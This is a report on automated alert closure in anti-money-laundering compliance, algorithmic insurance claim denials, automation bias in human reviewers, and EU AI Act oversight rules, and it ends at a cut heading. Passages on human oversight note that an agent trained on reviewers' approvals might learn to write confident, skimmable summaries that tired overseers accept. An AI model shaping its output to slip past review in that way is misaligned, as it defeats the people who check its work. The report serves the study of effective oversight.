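FinCEN found that management had focused on resources instead of repairs and had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars. The bank expected the new settings to double its investigations, adding about 16,000 a month and requiring some 750 more employees, according to UA.NEWS's *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026). That is about 21 investigations a month for each new employee, or about one per working day. After lowering the threshold, the bank searched its past activity once and found that it had failed to file nearly 8,900 SARs, covering almost $4 billion. A SAR records a suspicion, so some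 of this money was presumably legitimate.

### How much did the software miss?

The OCC's figure for missed activity is hard to interpret because two sources describe it differently. Crowley and Priamursky report that between 2019 and 2023, investigators never received 18% to 44% of the suspicious activity that the system had captured. The *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026) from their own law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, uses the same percentages for potentially suspicious activity for which the bank filed no SAR, either because the software did not open a case or because it did and there were too few investigators to handle it.

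On the first account, the whole shortfall arose before anyone reviewed the alerts, whereas on the second, an unknown part of it arose because cases sat in a queue. In 2024, after the bank had lowered its threshold, 200,000 alerts had no investigator assigned. If an alert waits a year for review, the launderer is as safe during that year as if the software had closed it, although the bank can still find the alert. The Treasury said that the late reports were of limited use to law enforcement.

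Some activity never triggered an alert. High-risk customers deposited tens of billions of dollars in money orders and similar instruments with effectively no monitoring. For several years, police inquiries, subpoenas and other outside events prompted more than a third of the bank's investigations. Legal 500 suggests treating a high share of such cases as a warning. That seems sensible, because the share is one of the few signs of missed cases that come from outside the bank. The share understates the problem, though, because the police ask only about people they already suspect.

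Crowley and Priamursky describe another fault, which probably belongs to the sanctions part of the case. The system automatically released payments that matched criteria an analyst had previously cleared as a false positive. For example, an analyst might correctly clear a payment to a shipping firm in March because the firm's name merely resembles that of a sanctioned company. If the government sanctions the shipping firm in June and the software reuses the March clearance, a new payment to it goes through.

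People at the bank also failed to act on cases they had seen. Two online car-auction customers received more than 680,000 money orders in under five years, many of them in sequence and just below the $3,000 limit at which the bank must identify the buyer. Compliance staff recommended closing one customer's accounts in 2022, after more than 100 money-laundering cases. The relationship team called the customer "a large and valued client", and the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead. Many payments with signs of Chinese money-laundering networks also went through after the bank had lowered its threshold. Better automation would have put more cases in front of people, but some of those people had a commercial reason to keep the customer.

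Responding to the penalties, the bank said it had invested billions of dollars in technology, had thousands of employees working against financial crime, and was far along with the repairs (quoted in Business Today's *Bank of America hit by $1.2 billion penalty*).

### What carries over from rules to agents

Crowley and Priamursky argue that if readable rules could fail for nearly seven years, AI tools whose reasoning is harder to check are even riskier. They may be right, but Bank of America's experience gives their argument little support, because the bank's employees could read the rules and their tests found the faults. The bank kept the threshold because lowering it was expensive. A bank that uses an agent will face the same temptation to save money, because someone still has to decide how suspicious an alert must look before it reaches an analyst.

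An agent could lead a bank into close equivalents of the other faults too. Instead of setting a risk factor to zero, as Bank of America did, the bank might instruct the agent to treat exempt customers as low-risk. The agent might also reuse old clearances, as Bank of America did, by closing a new alert because someone had closed a similar one. If the agent handles most alerts, then within a year or two most of the past cases it finds will be ones it closed itself. It could then repeat a single early mistake hundreds of times, treating each repetition as further precedent. A bank can prevent this by letting the agent consult only closures that a person has confirmed, and by giving each clearance an expiry date.

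Agents are harder to inspect than fixed rules. Anyone who opens a rule-based system's settings can see a value set to zero, but an agent might play down structuring by a familiar customer without being instructed to, and the bank would learn this only from testing. The bank can, for example, give the agent a mix of innocent alerts and old alerts that led to suspicious activity reports (SARs), then count how many of the SAR cases it closes. This test covers only the kinds of crime the bank recognised. At Bank of America, a test set built from past SARs would have included few of the unmonitored money orders.

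In other respects an agent should be better than a points system. A rule that counts cash deposits can easily flag a restaurant's busy December as structuring, while a language model can compare the pattern with earlier years and read the notes on the account. It can also write down why it closed the alert, so that a later reviewer can check the explanation.

### Starling's agent and FIS's agent

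In autumn 2026, Starling, a UK bank, and FIS, a US company, presented agents that handle money-laundering alerts but have different powers. The Paypers (2026) reports that Starling uses an agent that takes an alert from the monitoring system, investigates it, writes the record and issues a decision within 17 seconds. FIS's agent can only make recommendations for an analyst to confirm, and the system logs each recommendation with its reasons and the analyst's final decision.

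| | Starling Bank | FIS, with Amalgamated Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | In use | Amalgamated is still deploying it |
| Who issues the decision | The agent; Starling has not disclosed how far people review it | An analyst |
| Figures on speed | A decision within 17 seconds | Projected cuts of over 90% in Level 1 review, about 98% in Level 2 investigation and over 80% in drafting SARs |
| Figures on missed cases | None reported | None reported |

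Starling's 17-second figure comes from a working system, but it doesn't measure whether the decisions are right. Amalgamated's figures are projections that compare its current workflow with what it expects the agent to do, not results from live use. Neither set of figures shows how many suspicious alerts the agent dismisses, which is needed to fill in the table of 100,000 alerts.

Starling has not said whether its agent closes alerts without human review, an analyst confirms every closure, or people check a sample. It also has not published the number of alerts, the false-positive rate or how long investigations used to take. Bernadette Smith, its chief customer and banking officer, expects this work to depend in future on agents operating in milliseconds rather than on larger teams of analysts. No analyst can confirm decisions at that speed, so her forecast implies that alerts will eventually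 be closed automatically.

FIS's requirement of confirmation looks much safer, but if the projections hold, the analyst may have little left to do. By the estimate FIS uses, automating all data collection would save analysts at most 60% of their time. To save 98%, the agent would also have to do nearly all of the analysis. The analyst would then have six minutes for an investigation that takes five hours today. That may be enough to confirm an obvious case, but not to reconstruct a doubtful one from the bank records.

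Sean Searby, Amalgamated's chief information and operations officer, told The Paypers that investigators remain accountable for the final decision. If the bank expects them to work at the projected speed, they could be accountable for decisions they had little time to check. Amalgamated could reduce this pressure by counting only the time saved on easy alerts and letting analysts spend an afternoon on a hard one. But a projected average cut of 98% in investigation time leaves little room for that. If investigations averaged five hours before, the projection allows six minutes each, so one that still takes four hours would use the time allotted to 40 cases.

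The agent also depends on what the bank knows about its customers. CFSB did not understand some of its customers' businesses. At a bank like that, the agent would start from a poor description of the customer and might produce a well-sourced explanation of why a strange payment was normal.

### The case for letting software close alerts

If software never closes an alert, the bank's staff must review every one. At ten minutes each, 100,000 alerts take nearly 17,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for nine people, and 90% to 95% of that time goes on customers who did nothing wrong. US financial institutions spend an estimated $35 billion to $40 billion a year on preventing money laundering, according to 2023 figures cited by FIS. Reviewers can also become less careful, and an analyst who has dismissed dozens of false alarms in a day may well dismiss the next alert without reading it.

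Closing innocent alerts quickly also helps customers, because fewer strangers read their payment history and fewer customers risk losing an account over a misunderstanding. The Trump administration has made account closures a political issue, though its concern is with banks that drop customers for their politics, religion or lawful business. According to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026), federal prosecutors reportedly sent subpoenas to several large banks about this in June 2026.

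The best argument for auto-closure is that a bank with too few analysts will leave alerts unread anyway. Bank of America did so both through its threshold and by leaving 200,000 alerts unassigned. If software reliably closes the 90,000 easiest alerts, analysts can give each of the other 10,000 nine or ten times as much attention. In the worked example, nearly half of those would be suspicious, compared with one in twenty before, and analysts are likely to stay more alert when they find something more often.

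But the argument holds only if the bank uses the time it saves to investigate more customers. If it instead cuts the team and keeps the same threshold, customers just below the threshold will still go uninvestigated. Bank of America said it needed about 750 more people to investigate those customers. If an agent halved the time for each investigation, the same extra work would take about 375 people, and refusing to lower the threshold would be harder to defend. For a bank that has been missing cases, using an agent to help investigate these customers is better than using it to close alerts automatically, because it adds investigations where the bank had none.

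Closing an alert automatically is easiest to justify when it has a specific explanation that software can check. For example, if an employer pays the same salaries on the same day every month and the total keeps triggering a rule, software can verify the pattern and close the alert. Automatic closure is harder to justify when the only reason is that nothing in the file looks wrong, because a file can also look clean when the bank knows little about the customer.

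### What supervisors expect

Recent American enforcement suggests that a bank may let software close alerts if it can show that the software suits its customers and still works. Financial Services Perspectives (2026), a law firm's commentary, concludes from the CFSB order that banks should regularly validate their models and test their thresholds, particularly when they add products or customers. It also advises them to check that their budget, technology and staffing can absorb the risk of a new payments partner before they take one on. The OCC had already criticised Bank of America's monitoring models, staffing and internal audit in a December 2024 order. FinCEN's order now requires the bank to hire a consultant to assess whether its technology is effective.

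Legal 500 recommends that a bank adopt an objective tolerance for false negatives, meaning a limit on how many reportable cases its monitoring may miss. Bank of America had none for most of the period. Managers may dislike signing a document that accepts missing some crimes, but every threshold already accepts this. How the bank sets the limit matters more. Bank of America based the "permissible" loss of SARs in its 2021 plan on the caseload it wanted to reduce. A bank that starts from the risk would settle on a limit of, say, 2% and then hire or automate until it met that figure.

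Under a rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026, supervisors could act on a bank's failure to maintain its programme only if the failure was "significant or systemic". FinCEN also says it does not intend to second-guess a bank's "reasonable determinations regarding appropriate resource allocation". Auto-closure is a decision about resources, so banks will probably cite this language to defend it. The rule should protect a bank that tests its closures and accepts a small, known error rate. It would be a poor defence for a bank in Bank of America's position, because a threshold is hard to call reasonable when the bank's own tests have contradicted it for three years. It is less clear whether the rule would protect a bank that never tested its closures. Unless supervisors treat the lack of testing as unreasonable in itself, the rule could reward banks for not testing.

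FinCEN's October 2025 guidance confirmed that banks may leave decisions not to file undocumented, according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End Developments in Anti-Money Laundering*. That saves analysts writing time, but the reasoning doesn't extend to software, which can record its grounds for each closure with little extra work. Without those records, a consultant who later has to search for missed cases, as at CFSB, would struggle to tell which closures shared the same fault.

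In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) showed some of what it expects when it fined Starling about €34 million in 2024. According to The Paypers' summary of the findings, Starling had checked customers against only part of the UK sanctions list until early 2023. It had no formal method for testing and calibrating its screening systems, and its managers received no information on the number of sanctions alerts or how it was changing. The FCA linked the failings to growth that outpaced the bank's controls, and the OCC later found a similar problem at CFSB.

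These findings concern sanctions screening up to 2023, not the new agent, and a fine shows less precisely than a rule what a bank must do. But the same demands make sense for an agent that decides alerts in seconds. Managers would need to see how many alerts it closes each week and why, and someone would need a set method for checking how many were closed wrongly. Starling may well have both by now, but its customers cannot tell, although the FCA can ask.

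## What makes human review effective

Most of the safeguards insurers and banks offer depend on a person confirming what software proposes. A physician can often satisfy such a review requirement by signing after a glance, but is unlikely to catch an error without spending much longer on the file.

A review is effective if the reviewer would usually notice a wrong proposal and change it. She needs enough time for each file and the competence to judge it, which for a spinal operation means more than a general medical licence. She needs the original evidence, such as the clinical notes or bank records, as well as whatever software extracted from them. She also needs the authority to reach a different result, and she must not lose pay, miss targets or face extra paperwork because she disagreed.

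Meeting one condition seldom makes up for missing another. A specialist who has an hour to review a case cannot find an infection that is missing from the material she receives. A reviewer who sees everything may still approve the agent's decision if each disagreement counts against her monthly figures.

### Cigna's PxDx system

Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, uses a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to review bills after treatment, not for prior authorization. The software compares a test's code with the patient's diagnosis code and pays the claim if Cigna's coverage policy accepts the pair. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a physician who works for Cigna, to sign the denial. On paper, this is the arrangement most state laws require, in which software may approve claims but only a physician may deny them.

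In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, citing internal records, reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files, and one described signing 50 in ten seconds.

Cigna disputes much of this. In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, The Cigna Group describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that involves no AI. Cigna's lawyers set out its defence in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that gives both sides' positions in a class action by patients.

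| Condition | ProPublica's account | Cigna's account |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.2 seconds per claim on average | The figure is inaccurate, and written coverage policies allow an efficient review |
| Competence | Physicians signed but did not use their medical judgment | The medical directors are highly skilled |
| Original evidence | The doctors did not see patient records | The doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim |
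| Authority to disagree | Doctors clicked and submitted whole batches | Doctors could approve a denial if they agreed with it |
| No penalty | Monthly scorecards showed how fast each doctor had cleared PxDx cases | Doctors have no incentive to deny claims |

The exact number of seconds spent on each claim may not matter much. According to the scorecards, one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Those months had about 41 weekdays, so even if she had done nothing else for eight hours each weekday, she would have had about ten seconds per claim.

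The lack of original evidence was a more basic problem, and the two accounts nearly agree on it. Cigna's list of what its doctors reviewed does not include the patient's medical record. Even with ten minutes, a doctor looking at the same two codes would have seen the same mismatch.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 vitamin D test because of bone pain, and it confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not medically necessary. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, which van Terheyden could hardly have documented without a test. An independent doctor read the record and overturned the denial seven months after the test. Reviewers need access to the evidence, but having it doesn't guarantee a sensible decision, since the second Cigna doctor apparently had the records and still got it wrong.

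Cigna's best defence is that these decisions hardly need a physician. PxDx covers about 50 low-cost services, such as chemical peels and vitamin D screening, and pays 94% of the claims automatically. The patient has already had the treatment, and a clinic that used the wrong code can resubmit the claim. Cigna adds that Medicare also denies claims whose diagnosis codes don't fit. If the only question is whether two codes match, software can check that and a physician's signature adds nothing. But in that case the insurer should present the refusal as a coding problem. Cigna instead made a judgment about van Terheyden when it told him that his test was medically unnecessary.

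Cost helps explain why the reviews were so short. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and a physician read the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars to process. Cigna would have lost money by reviewing these claims properly, so the saving depended on a review that cost almost nothing. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal PxDx denials, so its doctors would rarely learn of their mistakes.

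In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the patients' lawsuit proceed. Cigna had argued that because its medical directors used the PxDx tool, it complied with health plans that require a medical director to decide. According to Courthouse News, Judge Dale Drozd rejected a reading of the plans that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling on whether the patients had stated a valid case, and has not found that Cigna's doctors behaved this way. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but let some patients pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services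 are medically necessary.

On 30 October 2026 the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, as Hoff (2026) reported. Under the timetable both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the class, and the patients have until 15 March to reply. Cigna argues that the reasons for denial differ from claim to claim, while the patients answer that one process produced all the denials. The class dispute therefore overlaps with the main question in the case, because millions of denials are easier to try together if no doctor judged them individually.

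### Why attentive reviewers still agree

If ProPublica is right, Cigna's doctors barely looked at the claims. But a reviewer who does look may still accept a wrong proposal because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. A physician who confirms a wrongful denial makes an error of commission, while an analyst who ignores an odd payment because the agent didn't flag it makes an error of omission.

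Anchoring can affect a reviewer who believes she is judging independently. People who see a proposed answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it. A reviewer who might have granted twelve sessions of physiotherapy without a suggested number may settle on nine after seeing a proposal of eight.

Approval fatigue builds up over a shift, and someone who has approved a hundred harmless proposals may not read the next one carefully. Skill loss takes longer. A nurse who works from summaries for two years may get slower and less accurate at reading full records. A break can relieve fatigue, but it doesn't stop a recommendation at the top of the page from influencing the reviewer, so an employer has to know which problem is affecting its reviews.

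### Experiments with wrong advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI tool's answers with their cited sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

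Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases (65%) where their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. When no source seemed to support the AI's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, but when at least one seemed to, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign supporting citations at random, so the wrong answers that looked well supported may also have come from harder questions.

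Even so, the result matters for agents such as the one from FIS, which links each statement about a bank alert to a source record. The links make checking faster, but an analyst may be more likely to believe a statement linked to a genuine record that doesn't quite prove it than a statement with no record.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography experiment, also compared people's answers before and after AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). On the overall figures, the feedback would raise average accuracy even if the AI were right only 30% of the time, so average accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

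A randomised trial in which pathologists read lung cases with and without AI help was more reassuring. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), their accuracy fell after AI help in 32 observations (0.6%), and 12 of those (0.2% of all observations) met the strict definition of harm from adopting wrong advice. These rates aren't directly comparable with the dermatology result because they are shares of all observations, not only those in which the AI was wrong. The pathologists could also examine the original tissue images themselves, which may have helped them resist wrong advice.

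Human review seems to work less well when the AI's output is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research on medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI. An insurer's reviewer with a 300-page record and a one-page summary has to read much of the record to check the summary.

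The best-known figures come from an older mammography experiment, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The radiologists were told the suggestions came from a new AI product, but they did not, and few working systems would be wrong in 30% of cases. But reviewers at work may see hundreds of good suggestions in a row before a bad one, so they have more reason to trust the system.

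Reviewers' competence helps, but it is unclear how much. In a simulation with written breast-imaging cases, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced training cut the odds of automation bias by about 90%, but the analysis included only 20 residents. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, which concerns collapsed lungs, notes that junior doctors gain most from correct advice and are also the most easily misled by incorrect advice. An insurer that uses AI so that it can employ less experienced reviewers would be relying on the people least able to correct the AI's mistakes.

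Warnings and explanations have not reliably helped clinicians resist wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that clinicians in earlier chest X-ray research followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more often with the proposed diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

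None of these experiments involved insurance reviewers or bank analysts. Reviewers at work are probably more vulnerable in some ways, because they handle far more cases, may have quotas, and don't have a researcher watching them. But they apply written criteria, which give them something firmer to check a proposal against than a radiologist has when judging a faint shadow.

A more radical objection to human review is that it may add nothing to the AI's accuracy, and if so, an insurer might ask why it should pay for a physician. *AI Consilium* describes three randomised trials of physicians using AI, from 2024 to 2026, and the combination did not reliably outperform the AI alone in any of them. The trials tested clinical reasoning, whereas an insurer's reviewer may also have to phone a therapist or notice that a record belongs to someone else. Still, the objection is strong against a review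 that meets none of the conditions, because a hurried signature costs money and makes a decision look safer than it is.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point about industrial automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared in the rare cases when they have to step in.

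Agents make review harder because they produce plans, actions and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, while repeatedly asking for permission to continue. People respond by approving without reading. Over time they lose the habit of checking and then, Mitchell and colleagues argue, the knowledge they need to check. If developers also train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to write the confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve, which would make later errors even harder to spot.

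This position paper draws on other people's studies. Much of its evidence about agents concerns programmers who use coding tools, and some of that evidence is the programmers' own reports that the work is dull. The paper also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from checking whether a patient needs a wheelchair.

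The argument about fatigue probably applies to claims and compliance at least as well as to coding. A programmer approves steps in a project she chose, whereas a claims reviewer may be reading her fortieth request for the same scan that day. When a coding agent is wrong, the programmer often finds out because the program fails. A physician who confirms a wrongful denial usually doesn't find out, and an analyst who confirms a wrongful closure is even less likely to.

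The difficulty of following an agent's every step matters less in claims review, because the reviewer receives a finished proposal and doesn't have to supervise the agent while it works. In prior authorization, nothing happens to the patient's coverage until she decides. If she has the original record and enough time, she can check the result against the criteria without knowing how the agent reached it.

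Loss of skill is plausible here but has the least direct evidence. An analyst who joined a bank in 2020 may have learned to recognise money laundering partly by gathering account records herself. If an agent now does that work, a new analyst may never develop the same feel for what is normal. But much of the work is clerical, and analysts who spend that time on difficult cases instead could get better at them. A bank could test whether skill is declining by having analysts investigate a few cases each quarter without the agent and comparing their accuracy over time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unaided work to preserve skill, so these cases would also serve that purpose.

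Mello and colleagues similarly warn that if insurance staff cannot spot wrong outputs and keep accepting them, tools that learn from those acceptances may get worse. An insurer can largely avoid this by training its software only on decisions that a second, independent clinician has checked.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider whether people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise. They also doubt that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary. For routine decisions, higher accuracy can make the remaining errors harder to catch. If an agent is wrong once in 1,000 proposals and a reviewer handles 50 a day, she will see about one error a month, and hardly anyone can stay alert for errors that rare.

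### The Stanford proposal on hard cases

Mello and colleagues use the phrase "toothless human-in-the-loop" for reviews that satisfy the law but may not catch wrongful denials. They worry that an AI-written summary gives the reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer, and that insurers press reviewers to follow AI recommendations to cut costs. They describe these concerns as growing but did not measure how often either problem occurs. They assessed tools at Stanford's hospitals, where some staff who prepared coverage requests understood very little about generative AI and its weaknesses.

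Mello and colleagues propose requiring insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess the complex ones without an AI-curated summary or a recommendation to deny. They accept that this would save less time.

Under the proposal, reviewers would read the original evidence without a summary to anchor their judgment. Its main weakness is that a tired physician with a 300-page file may skip a page that a summary would have mentioned. A possible compromise is to let software index the file, showing where the therapy notes and test results are without interpreting them. An insurer could test this by giving reviewers the same closed files with a summary, an index or neither, and counting the important facts they miss.

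If software approves the easy requests, a reviewer knows that it didn't approve the files she receives, even when its recommendation is removed. The insurer could hide this by mixing in some unmarked files that the software would have approved. An attestation alone would be easy to give and hard to check, so regulators would also need logs of which documents reviewers opened before refusing a request.

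### Remedies and their evidence

Mitchell and colleagues recommend having reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. This prevents anchoring on the AI's answer, but it doesn't stop reviewers from deferring to it afterwards. The dermatology physicians answered first and still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. No group in that experiment saw the AI's answer first, so the number of right answers preserved by the precaution is unknown. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that used AI as a first opinion in one workflow and as a second opinion in another. Both workflows improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, so seeing the AI's answer first is not necessarily harmful overall.

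Recording the first decision also shows which reviewers changed their minds after seeing the AI's view, and in which direction. An insurer could have a second physician examine every case in which a reviewer switched from approval to denial. Recording first decisions takes considerable time, because reviewers have to do the whole job before the AI can help. An insurer might therefore do it only for a random tenth of the files and for any treatment where a wrongful denial could cause lasting harm.

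Tracking how often reviewers disagree with the software is much cheaper, but the figure is easy to misread. Suppose software proposes 1,000 denials, of which 50 are wrong. A perfect reviewer agrees with 95% of the proposals, one who catches half the errors agrees with 97.5%, and one who reads nothing agrees with 100%. A manager would struggle to tell the first two apart, especially without knowing how many proposals were wrong. Changes over time are more useful, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching whether disagreement declines during a shift. They also suggest checking whether reviewers spend no longer on complicated files than on simple ones.

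An employer can measure more directly whether reviewers catch errors by planting proposals it knows to be wrong and counting how many they reject. The planted proposals have to be realistic, and the system must stop a planted denial from reaching a patient. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. A reviewer who catches 13 of 20 planted errors scores 65%, but her true rate could plausibly be between 43% and 82%. If a team catches 65% of 200 planted errors, the range for the team narrows to about 58% to 71%.

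Mitchell and colleagues propose using reviewers' results on planted errors to decide when they need breaks, rotation or retraining, but they don't test whether this improves later decisions. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start to focus on scoring well. If reviewers learn that planted errors always involve a missing test result, they will look for missing test results. Reviewers would be less tempted to do this if their scores were used to change workloads before being used to discipline anyone.

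The case for workload limits rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. At ten minutes per claim, the 121,000 denials that one Cigna doctor signed in two months would have taken her about ten years. The claims may not have needed ten minutes each, but no amount of training could have made her review thorough at that volume. Cigna's monthly scorecards contained the data needed to spot this problem, but Cigna apparently used them to track speed. A minimum time per file would help less than it seems, because a reviewer can leave the file open while doing something else. A limit on files per day is harder to evade and removes the reward for rushing.

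Second readers help most if they judge independently. If two reviewers each miss 35% of wrong proposals and their mistakes are unrelated, about 12% get past both. A second reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation and a colleague's signature will probably miss many of the same errors. The AI can also act as the second reader, checking a decision a person has already made. In the study of collapsed lungs, even emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with the AI's help. An insurer could let the physician decide first and then have software point out evidence she may have overlooked, including evidence for approval.

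Human review does not work well if the reviewer's employer gains from a particular answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit from approving the AI's output and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. WISeR requires a clinician to confirm each refusal, but the companies that arrange this review earn money only from refusals that stand.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

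The EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions law. Article 14 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the outputs, and override or disregard them. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

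The Act thus addresses competence and authority directly, but it sets no minimum time per case and does not regulate how employers pay or rank reviewers. The ability to override the system, which the Act emphasizes, is also fairly weak protection. Cigna says its doctors were free not to sign a denial, but ProPublica's account suggests they seldom spent long enough on a case to use that freedom. The chest X-ray research also gives little reason to think that making reviewers aware of automation bias will protect them from it.

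Coverage depends on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, including healthcare. It also includes systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, and systems that triage emergency patients. A tool that helps a public health insurer refuse rehabilitation would probably fall in the first category. A private insurer's tool for deciding claims is less clearly covered, because deciding whether to pay for a treatment is different from pricing a policy.

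The list does not include banks' systems for closing money-laundering alerts. Its entry on creditworthiness covers lending decisions and excludes software that detects financial fraud. A bank's agent could therefore dismiss thousands of alerts without Article 14 requiring anyone to oversee it, though financial supervisors can still demand controls.

The Act also exempts some listed systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment, if they pose no significant risk. A developer might use this exemption for software that sorts or summarises files. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people by using personal data to evaluate, for example, their health, behaviour or finances. A tool that predicts how long a patient will need care would probably count as profiling, while one that only puts documents in date order would not.

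These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until then, a public insurer in the EU can use such a tool without meeting Article 14, although the GDPR already restricts solely automated decisions.

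## What an agent may read and do on its own

A reviewer can correct an agent's mistake only if she sees the proposed action before it takes effect, and much of an agent's work seems too minor to review. No hospital asks a physician to approve every file a program opens or every message it forwards. But these clerical steps can determine when a patient gets treatment or who learns about her illness. The harm they can do depends on what the hospital, insurer or bank allows the agent to read, change and send.

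### Writing to the medical record

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that her father reacted badly to penicillin. Software that transcribes the visit drafts a note that wrongly lists her as allergic to penicillin. A doctor who reads the draft can delete the line, but if an agent saves the note on its own, the error becomes part of the patient's permanent record. A year later, another doctor treating her for pneumonia sees the entry and chooses a less suitable antibiotic. By then other programs may have copied the error into a referral and a prior authorization request, so correcting the original note won't remove it everywhere.

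Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed 20 people in the United States about AI agents in healthcare between August and December 2025. The participants were developers, people who bring AI into hospitals, and clinicians who use it. One participant, the head of a healthcare AI startup, warned that putting patient histories into permanent records without human oversight would lead to "terrible mistakes" once the number of patients was large enough. If one note in 2,000 contains a dangerous error, a hospital that writes 400,000 notes a year will add 200 notes with dangerous errors to its records.

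The participants disagreed about what an agent is. Developers meant software that plans, divides up a task and uses tools, while clinicians mostly meant the automation of fixed steps. Nearly all said the systems in use needed constant human oversight, and one called them "0% autonomous". They thought agents worked best in documentation, billing, scheduling and prior authorization, because mistakes there do less harm.

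That is doubtful for prior authorization. If an agent at the clinic leaves a failed course of physiotherapy out of the request, the insurer may refuse to cover the operation that should have followed. The study is also better evidence of how people in the field see agents than of how often agents fail. The researchers found some participants through referrals, and they list only two of the 20 as clinical end users.

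### Sorting patient messages by urgency

A heart patient writes to her clinic to ask for more water tablets and mentions that she has started sleeping in an armchair. An agent labels the message a non-urgent refill request and puts it in a queue that staff answer within three days. A nurse would probably have noticed the mention of the armchair, because a patient who can't breathe lying flat may have worsening heart failure. The agent's label delayed her care, even though nobody had refused her anything.

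Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research in which language models that scored well on medical questions often overstated their confidence or failed to refer uncertain cases to a clinician. One of their participants pointed out that a moderate error rate may be tolerable in primary care, where a follow-up visit can correct the mistake, but not in an emergency room. A clinic's inbox contains both kinds of case, and the agent has to distinguish them using a few lines of text.

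The clinic could let the agent move messages forward in the queue but never back. But staff can read only so many messages a day, so if the agent moves 300 messages ahead of the heart patient's, she waits longer even though it never moved hers. The clinic would also need a maximum wait for every message and a nurse who skims the supposedly routine ones on the day they arrive.

### Renewing a prescription in Utah

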